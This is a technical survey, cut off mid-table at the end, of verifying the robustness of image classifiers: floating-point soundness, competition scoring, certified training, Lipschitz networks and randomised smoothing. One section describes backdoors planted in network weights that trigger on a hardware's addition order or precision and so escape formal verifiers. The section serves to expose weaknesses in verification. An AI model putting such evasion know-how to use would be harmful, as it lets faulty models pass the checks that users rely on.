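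Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the deployed program. If that order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always produce those orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

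To test real verifiers, they hid sums of this kind as triggers in an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. When a sum gives an unexpected result, the network switches to wrong labels and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. One type of trigger responds to arithmetic precision. Three others respond to the order of addition and differ in how hard they are for a verifier to detect.

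The researchers ran the order triggers in eight settings, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on the networks, in ten configurations. The last column shows how many configurations failed to detect the backdoor on at least one of 100 test images.

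| Trigger | Settings that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision different from the verifier's | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the easy trigger reduced accuracy to 0.11% when the network processed one image at a time, but accuracy was 98.11% with batches of ten. Most engineers would consider this change in batch size harmless.

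The researchers built the triggers into the weights deliberately, and the hardest one never activated in any setting they tried, so these experiments don't show that proofs about ordinary networks are usually wrong. The main risk is to a company that obtains a pre-trained classifier from someone it doesn't trust, because a verifier could certify a network that fails on the company's own machines. Networks without a designed trigger may also be at risk, since Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which changing the order of operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

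They describe what a practically sound verifier would need, but don't offer one. The deployment environment should be deterministic, and the verifier should use its order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, is another option. Either way, the proof would apply to a particular configuration, and the user might have to repeat it after changing the GPU, the library or even the batch size.

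### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for other programs, and they account for floating-point rounding. Rounding can break a property that holds mathematically. For example, the output of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), should never fall when x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

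Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers, including ESBMC, on 912 small C programs for which the correct verdict was known. The programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict for 3%, and no verdict for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

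The software verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they stopped being useful well before the number of parameters became an issue. The largest network in the benchmark has about 150 times fewer parameters than ResNet-50. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference, so missing definitions of those functions don't explain the poor results. Most of the verifiers improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the benchmark, but Manino and colleagues still conclude that software verifiers aren't ready for neural networks.

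### Two sets of results in 2025

The organisers of VNN-COMP had the same problem in 2025. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published the results under two rules. The exact rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organisers rerun it. The tolerant rule also accepts one that falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

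Suppose a counterexample gives a margin of −0.0000002 on the verifier's GPU but +0.0000003 on the organisers' machine. The exact rule rejects the counterexample and the tolerant rule accepts it. Neither result shows what sign the margin would have in real-number arithmetic.

The choice of rule had a large effect on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs but correct and robust answers almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks don't find the counterexamples. The original collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

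The 2025 competition used 50 properties from a benchmark of this type, all of them false. NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tools lost points for all 30 answers under the tolerant rule but for none under the exact rule. NeuralSAT scored 84 out of 100 on this benchmark under the exact rule. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50. The scores don't show whether the false proofs came from rounding or some other bug, but in either case the proofs would have misled a user who relied on them.

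On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, NNV reported 190 of 200 instances as verified and came first under the exact rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 instances and NNV left only ten unanswered, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19, yet both received credit under the exact rule.

The cause of NNV's wrong answers is unknown. They may come from a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which NNV's developers included because it works better on large networks. NNV took between 75 and 80 seconds on nearly every image, which would fit a method that runs the network a fixed number of times, but there is no confirmation that NNV used this method on CIFAR-100.

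With a tolerance, a correct proof can also be penalised. PyRAT, whose developers claim floating-point soundness, received two penalties under the tolerant rule and none under the exact rule. PyRAT's proofs may have been right if the counterexamples only came close to violating the property.

Under the organisers' compromise for 2026, described by Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample can prove another tool wrong. If the output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalised. This protects correct proofs, but a false proof can also escape a penalty if every known counterexample is borderline. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also uses finite precision, so it can't settle borderline cases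 for every machine.

### Possible remedies

Outward rounding prevents errors in the verifier's own arithmetic from producing a false proof about the mathematical network, but it doesn't cover deployed software that performs the operations in a different order. It may also be unavailable on the fastest hardware. In 2026, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness only on CPUs, while many of the strongest results in the competition depend on GPUs.

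A verifier could also widen each neuron's limits by the worst-case error given above, which holds for every order of addition. In the example with 512 ones, this would add about 1,026 on each side, enough to include the unexpected result of 0. For ordinary weights the extra width would be much smaller, but it would grow from layer to layer, as other overestimates in the limits do. The formula also doesn't cover programs that compute convolutions with other algorithms, such as those based on Fourier transforms.

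Checkable proofs guard against bugs in the verifier. A counterexample is easy to check, but an answer of "robust" normally comes with no evidence. A proof-producing verifier also records the cases it considered and the inequalities that rule out a counterexample in each one. A separate, much simpler program can then check the record, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs in the competition is a longer-term goal.

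Large searches would produce very long records. Even at 100 bytes per case, the 1.1 billion cases in the drone controller's stability proof would take up 110 GB. A checked proof also applies to the deployed software only if its inequalities describe the arithmetic that software uses. If they describe real-number arithmetic instead, the hidden sum of 512 ones would pass the check.

### Are such failures rare?

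Some evidence suggests that numerical failures seldom matter in practice. Wu pointed out that the choice between the exact and tolerant rules in 2025 changed the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place. α,β-CROWN received no penalties under either rule that year, and in 2026 it had one incorrect result against 3,164 correct ones in the regular track. The true number of errors could be higher, however, because the organisers normally discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

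Rounding differences are also harmless if they change the margin by less than its verified lower bound. If two machines give margins that differ by 0.00001, a lower bound of 0.1 is safe on both. But branch and bound can stop as soon as its bounds are positive, so they may be barely above zero. A user can set the verifier to prove that the margin stays above a small threshold, such as 0.01, though it will then prove fewer images robust.

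This precaution is reasonable for a network the user trained, if the threshold exceeds the largest difference between machines. It doesn't protect against a deliberate backdoor, which can turn a lost 1 into a completely different set of scores. Manino and colleagues write that numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, but they cite the same two studies when they warn about an adversary who exploits rounding. How often this happens by accident in large classifiers is still an open question.

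## Can large networks be trained or built so that robustness can be proved?

Verification usually starts after training, when the weights are already fixed. But the weights, or even the design of the layers, can be chosen to make robustness easier to prove. This can make verification much faster, as when GPUPoly's time per image on an 18-layer network fell from minutes to milliseconds.

### Why ordinary training gives unprovable networks

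Ordinary training optimizes a network only to label the training images correctly. It does nothing to keep weights small or the inputs of ReLUs away from zero, so at a useful radius many neurons are unstable and the bounds are loose, however much memory is available.

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images found by an attack, makes the network harder to fool but often no easier to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in this way, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under attack. Given 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, the strong verifier MN-BaB proved none of them robust.

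The reported certified accuracy of about zero is based on only ten images, which are too few to establish it. Even if a quarter of all images were provably robust, there would be a 6% chance of finding none in a sample of ten. But the general finding isn't in dispute. De Palma (2026) also writes, in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, that verifiers can't handle adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite sustained progress in verification.

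### Training on a provable bound

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a picture. The ideal loss for robustness is the highest loss on any picture in the perturbation set, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss on the picture that an attack finds, which may underestimate this maximum. Certified training traditionally uses an upper bound on the maximum, computed from a verifier's bounds.

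With two labels, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose an attack reduces the margin to 1, while interval bounds prove only that it never falls below −3. The corresponding losses are 0.31 and 3.05, and the true worst-case loss lies between them. Training that lowers the loss under attack may not lower the loss computed from the bounds, and then the network resists the attack but the bounds still can't prove it robust.

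The standard method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes lower and upper limits for every neuron at each training step and calculates the loss from the lowest margins those limits allow. Training then narrows the intervals, mainly by shrinking weights and making neurons stable. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with an advanced adversarial method.

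Surprisingly, tighter bounds often work less well than looser ones as a training loss. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of the loss, because training moves in small steps and interval bounds respond to them more smoothly than tighter relaxations do. The pattern isn't universal. In CTBench's CIFAR-10 results, CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds at the output, had higher certified accuracy than plain IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

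### Over-regularisation and how to relax it

IBP's weakness is that it also penalises errors that the intervals allow but the network cannot make. In the earlier example of y₁ + y₂, intervals gave a range twice as wide as the true one because they do not account for the x₂ terms cancelling. Training on intervals pushes the network away from such harmless cancellations and from many other useful patterns of weights. This over-regularisation lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

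Mao and colleagues measure its strength by propagation tightness, the true width of the output range divided by the interval width, computed on a linear approximation of the network. It is 0.5 in the example. A value near 1 means that the intervals are almost exact, but it is also a sign of a heavily constrained network. At small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii there was no clear relation, and some ways of loosening the constraint could make the result worse.

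SABR relaxes the constraint by computing intervals only for a small box around an adversarial image, which it finds by running an attack within the perturbation set. If the box has a tenth of the perturbation set's radius, the intervals in the first layer are a tenth as wide.

MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × interval loss

With τ = 0.1, the example gives 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.05, or about 0.58. Setting τ to 0 gives adversarial training and 1 gives IBP, so a developer can choose any compromise between them.

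Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst case. The final proofs are still sound, because after training a verifier has to cover the whole perturbation set, but that verifier has to be better than plain intervals. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) explicitly designed an earlier method to leave the proof to a stronger verifier. They trained on attacks over a region at least 1.6 times as large as the one they wanted to verify, and added a penalty equal to the area of each unstable neuron's relaxation triangle, which is 1.5 for a neuron with limits of −1 and 3. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 78.19% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, using branch and bound for the proofs.

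### What CTBench found

Earlier papers on certified training often compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one, sometimes using different verifiers. CTBench puts the methods into one library, corrects errors in how earlier code rescaled values between layers, and tunes each method in the same way. The table gives some of its results for the seven-layer network, with all radii in the ℓ∞ norm.

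| Dataset and radius | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
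| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

For every network with certified training, the last two columns differ by less than 3.3 percentage points, so the verifier leaves very few images undecided. The problem is now that the networks get too many images wrong, rather than that their robustness is hard to prove.

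Tuning accounts for part of the progress reported in earlier papers. At 2/255, CTBench raised IBP's certified accuracy from the published 52.85% to 55.99% without changing the basic method. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points, which is still large, and MTL-IBP is also 11 points more accurate on unaltered images.

At 8/255, the newer methods improve certified accuracy over IBP by only 0.13 points, though they classify more unperturbed images correctly. Different methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, six certified networks all lacked a robustness proof for the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, almost every image would have had a proof for at least one network. Another variation on the same loss may therefore not help much with these images.

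Results since then have been somewhat better at small radii. At 2/255, the standard-width network in Kaulen's competition benchmark beat CTBench's MTL-IBP network by 4.7 points on unaltered images and 1.6 points in certified accuracy, but at 8/255 the two designs had almost the same certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained networks with published settings on separate code and got results close to the original ones, so the older figures seem reproducible, though not the best those methods can achieve.

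De Palma's 2026 work trains a new network, the student, to minimise a certified-training loss while also imitating the values in the last hidden layer of a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The teacher must itself be robust for this to work. De Palma reports that the method significantly improves the trade-off between accuracy and provability, and that students far exceed their teachers in certified accuracy.

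None of this work has yet reached industrial size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests on a seven-layer network, and its largest dataset is TinyImageNet. The main attempt at something bigger uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves 12,288 input values instead of 150,528. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), the source of MTL-IBP, reports markedly higher certified accuracy on these smaller images than earlier work. Even at this size, branch and bound needed so much computation that the researchers tried it only on networks trained with a weight of at least 0.05 on the interval part of the loss.

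### A certificate from one run of the network

Mao and colleagues restricted CTBench to the ℓ∞ norm because, they said, no scalable deterministic method of certified training existed for other norms. They overlooked Lipschitz-bounded networks, which had been scaled to full-size ImageNet photographs in the ℓ2 norm a year earlier.

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a Euclidean length of r never changes its list of scores by more than L × r. Suppose the winning label leads by a margin m. An attacker gets the most out of a limited change in the scores by lowering the winner and raising its closest rival by equal amounts. If each moves by t, the margin falls by 2t and the list of scores moves by √(t² + t²) = √2 × t. To close the margin, t must be m/2, so the scores must move by m/√2 and the input by at least

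r = m / (√2 × L)

Within this radius, the label can't change. For a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that this takes little computation. The margin comes from one ordinary run of the network, and L is the same for every picture, so there are no relaxations or cases to work through.

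### Why ordinary networks have useless Lipschitz bounds

Every network built from standard fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers has a Lipschitz constant, but *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead. The constant is 1 for a ReLU, and for a weighted sum it is the spectral norm, the most that the layer's weight table can stretch any input.

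If each of a network's 50 layers has a norm of 2, the product of the norms is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A margin of 0.5 then gives a certified radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to be useful for any picture.

The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, but the pair leaves every input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. For 50 layers made of 25 such pairs, the product is about 10¹⁵ and the true constant is still 1. The product is accurate only if every layer stretches the change in the same direction, which rarely happens in a real network.

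Rescaling the layers after training doesn't help, because it shrinks the margins and the bound by the same factor. Even an exact value of L might give only small certificates, as Brau and colleagues note, since ordinary training does nothing to push the boundaries between labels away from the images. So the network has to learn large margins while its layers stay within a known bound.

### Layers that preserve length

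If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm is a simple way to ensure this, but it can leave some directions shrinking at every layer. If each layer preserves length in one direction and halves it in another, 50 layers shrink the second direction by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The bound still holds, but most of the information needed for a large margin may be lost.

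An orthogonal weight table X avoids this because it rotates or reflects its input without changing the length of any vector. It satisfies XᵀX = I, where I is the table that leaves every input unchanged. The stretch factors of fifty orthogonal layers multiply to exactly 1, and the layers don't shrink any direction. Designers usually replace ReLU as well, since it discards all negative values. A common replacement is MinMax, which keeps both values in a pair and sorts them by size.

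Two popular components fit badly into this scheme. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a small network g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2, and the bound for 50 blocks is again about 10¹⁵. Self-attention, the operation transformers use to compare image patches, is worse because its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes, but *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of only 63.3% on CIFAR-10 for the best transformer variant tested, compared with 66.9% for the paper's own convolutional network.

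### From LiResNet to LipNeXt

That convolutional network, LiResNet, solved the problem with residual blocks by making g a plain convolution with no ReLU inside. The block x + g(x) is then a single linear operation, and a standard numerical method can estimate its norm closely. The nonlinear functions come between the blocks. The training loss penalises a large overall bound instead of forcing each layer to be orthogonal. It also increases the margin over all rival labels at once, rather than only the closest one.

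The ImageNet version had 12 blocks and 86 million parameters. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained it for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) on eight A100 GPUs. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, it reached 45.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 35.0% certified accuracy, which they describe as the first deterministic result on ImageNet. They could certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. A conventional verifier could take almost two years to do the same for VGG-16, though VGG-16 was not built for certification.

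*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applied the idea to networks with one and two billion parameters. Each network has 32 blocks, with two orthogonal weight matrices per block. The smaller version has a width of 4,096 values per image position, so these matrices hold 32 × 2 × 4,096² parameters, or 1.07 billion. The two-billion-parameter version has a width of 5,792.

Training orthogonal matrices used to take a lot of computation because each step rebuilt them from other parameters. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation. The rotation is small enough that a few terms of a series give it almost exactly, and a slower calculation once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

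The network also needs to combine information from different parts of the picture. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution acting on one channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture or flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts of some channels by one position up, down, left or right, which need no parameters.

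The table compares ImageNet results at two ℓ2 radii. BRONet is a 2025 convolutional network with orthogonal layers, and one version was also trained on computer-generated images. The LipNeXt paper uses separate networks for the two radii and lists its LiResNet at 51 million parameters instead of 86 million.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Unaltered, 1 | Certified, 1 |
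|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiResNet | 51 or 86 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, generated data | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The title's claim of billion-parameter models is accurate, and these certificates cover full-size photographs in which every pixel value may change. Training is also practical. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the smaller LipNeXt and the equivalent of 17.8 minutes for the larger one. Training the larger network for 400 epochs, the number used for LiResNet, would take about five days.

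Size alone raises certified accuracy less than the title might suggest. At a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated data, which has about 1/23 as many parameters. LipNeXt might gain from generated data too, as it did on CIFAR-10. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplied its parameters by 16 and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening it from 32 to 128 blocks at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

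The radii are small as well. With input values between 0 and 1, a radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,296 values by one step each, which is less than 1% of the values in an ImageNet photograph. At a radius of 1, about 65,000 values can change by one step. Changing all 150,528 values by one step each produces a change of length about 1.5, which is outside even the larger radius. The retriever problem allows changes of up to four steps per value, which is much further outside it.

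For the same reason, these percentages shouldn't be ranked with those from CTBench. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have a Euclidean length of 111/255, so an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 doesn't imply an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255. The ℓ∞ certificate doesn't imply the ℓ2 one either.

The certificates also assume that the bound of 1 holds for the weights as the computer stores them. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding, and each picture passes through 96 multiplications by tables that are meant to be orthogonal. If each multiplication stretched a change by 1% in the same direction, the true constant would be 2.6 instead of 1. Errors so large and well aligned are unlikely, but a user who needs a strict guarantee should compute the norms of the final tables and include them in L.

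### Is provability worth the lost accuracy?

LipNeXt mislabels 43 of every 100 unaltered ImageNet photographs, which would make it hard to sell however good its certificates are. A standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24 with a small fraction of the parameters. In CTBench, the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network classified 91.27% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 78.82% after training with MTL-IBP at 2/255, so it made 2.4 times as many mistakes. For a product that rarely faces an attacker, those additional mistakes would probably do more harm than the attacks.

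A company that does worry about attacks can also settle for adversarial training. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network in CTBench did about as well under attack as the MTL-IBP network, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 24 percentage points higher. By choosing MTL-IBP, the company would give up those 24 points for a certificate that rules out even attacks nobody has invented yet. This matters most if a single failure would be very damaging and an attacker has time to prepare.

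Networks trained for provable robustness now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 45.6% in 2023 to 57.0% in 2026, and certified accuracy rose from 35.0% to 41.2%. Since both rose, the trade-off between them isn't fixed. The best results are on CIFAR-10, where a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and generated training data reached 92.7% on unaltered images and 81.7% certified at the same radius, compared with 82.1% and 70.1% for LiResNet, which also used generated data. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers score in the high 90s on unaltered images, so for this dataset and this small radius the certified network is only a few points behind.

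Training for provable robustness works less well at larger radii and with more labels. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has stayed near 35%. In a 2023 experiment with LiResNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 reduced an ordinary network's performance by about 10% and the certified network's by about 30%. Industrial classifiers often have many labels, and each additional label adds another boundary that training has to push away from the images.

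Users who don't need certainty may also have a better option in randomised smoothing, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.08% certified accuracy on ImageNet for this method at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 (about 36/255). It takes 2,000 runs of the network per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one.

Certified training and Lipschitz layers both have to be in place when a network is trained. A company that already uses a large vision transformer can't get LipNeXt's certificates for it by adding a tool afterwards. It would have to train a different network, without standard attention, and accept whatever accuracy that network achieves.

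## What can be certified about a large classifier by running it many times?

Randomised smoothing works with a large classifier that is already in use, because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the picture can change the result of the vote.

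PixelDP, an early method of this kind, produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet photographs, but its theorem understated the radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact version of the theorem, which most later work uses.

### From votes to a radius

Let f be the ordinary network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after every input value has received independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Certifying a picture takes four steps:

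1. Run f on a few noisy copies, for example ten, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on many fresh noisy copies, often 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Compute from the count a lower limit p on the true probability of that label. The limit has a small chosen probability of being wrong, typically 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

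Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The full theorem also uses an upper limit q on the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The four steps use the worst case, q = 1 − p, in which the two formulas are equal. Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing those from the first vote would inflate the count for a label that won by chance.

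Suppose σ is 0.5 and f answers "golden retriever" on 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of the retriever photograph. Then p is about 0.796 and the radius is 0.41. If all 100,000 copies get this label, p still isn't 1, because a rare wrong answer may not have come up. If the true probability of the label is p, the chance that all 100,000 copies get it is p^100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.99993, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9.

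The theorem works because changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes. It divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its winning probability after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. If p is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, a change of length 0.25 lowers the probability to 0.63, and a change of length 0.42 lowers it to ½. No network can do worse than this, so the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose. Chance enters only through the estimate of p.

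### The price is paid in runs

The running time is the number of noisy copies multiplied by the time for one run. Unstable neurons, loose bounds and unusual layers don't affect it. Each run needs only as much memory as ordinary use of the classifier, without the large coefficient matrices of bound propagation.

However, the number of copies limits the radius. The table shows the largest radius possible with σ = 0.5, which is reached only when every copy gets the same label.

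| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the probability | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A network that takes five milliseconds per run needs more than eight minutes to classify 100,000 copies. Ten times as many copies would take almost an hour and a half and extend the radius by only 0.27. Adding more noise extends the radius faster, since R is proportional to σ, but f then has to recognise the object through the added noise.

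### The certificate belongs to the vote

The guarantee applies only to g, and f on its own may be as fragile as before. If a company certifies g but deploys f to save time, the guarantee doesn't cover the classifier its customers use.

A deployed vote only approximates g, because it uses a limited number of copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, the true winning probability may be barely above ½, and a small sample could easily favour another label. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues therefore tests whether the lead could be due to chance and abstains if it could. An attacker may still be able to force the system to abstain, even if they can't make it return a wrong label.

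The failure probability of 0.001 also applies to each image separately, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average.

### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee almost disappears

If all d input values change by ε, the change has a Euclidean length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.33/255. This is less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so the ℓ∞ guarantee covers no other image stored on that scale.

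The ℓ2 guarantee does cover a one-step change to any 16,000 or so of the image's 150,528 values, but it doesn't cover a slight change to the whole picture, which is what the retriever problem is about.

However they are analyzed, the votes alone can't certify any set that extends beyond the ℓ2 ball of radius R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the same vote probabilities, but its winning class loses the vote after that change. The votes can't rule out this classifier. They also can't certify an ℓ∞ box with a half-width above R/√d, because its corners lie outside the ball.

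Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that noise which guarantees a radius of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d at almost every pixel. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying the radius of 4/255 in the retriever problem would require a σ of about 1.6, although the input values only range from 0 to 1. At σ = 1, the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy photographs had only 44% accuracy on unaltered ones.

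Higher resolution offsets some of this. Averaging each block of four by four pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and cuts the noise to a quarter, while the main shapes survive. A finer image of the same scene can therefore tolerate a higher σ. If σ rises in proportion to the image's width, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Most networks classify very noisy pictures poorly unless trained on them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) addressed this for existing classifiers by adding a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from the picture before it reaches the classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together, and the classifier does not need retraining.

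In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noise. They combined a public 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-L, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer, without training either one.

The noise for smoothing has to match the noise the diffusion model knows. During training, the model sees pictures multiplied by √α with added noise of variance 1 − α, where a smaller α means more noise. Multiplying the smoothed picture by √α as well gives the right mixture if

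σ² = (1 − α)/α

Diffusion models usually take inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, which doubles every distance. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes noise with σ = 1, so α is 0.5.

An image generator normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used a single step. This takes far less computation, and the classifier was more accurate on the resulting pictures. They suspect that each further step, which adds a little new noise, can only destroy information about the original picture.

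The table gives ImageNet results at three ℓ2 radii. DRT is a 2021 method that trains several networks to vote together. The accuracy on unaltered photographs comes from the version used at a radius of 0.5.

| Method | Existing classifier, no retraining | Unaltered | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 2.0 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PixelDP (2019) | no | 33.0% | 16.0% | – | – |
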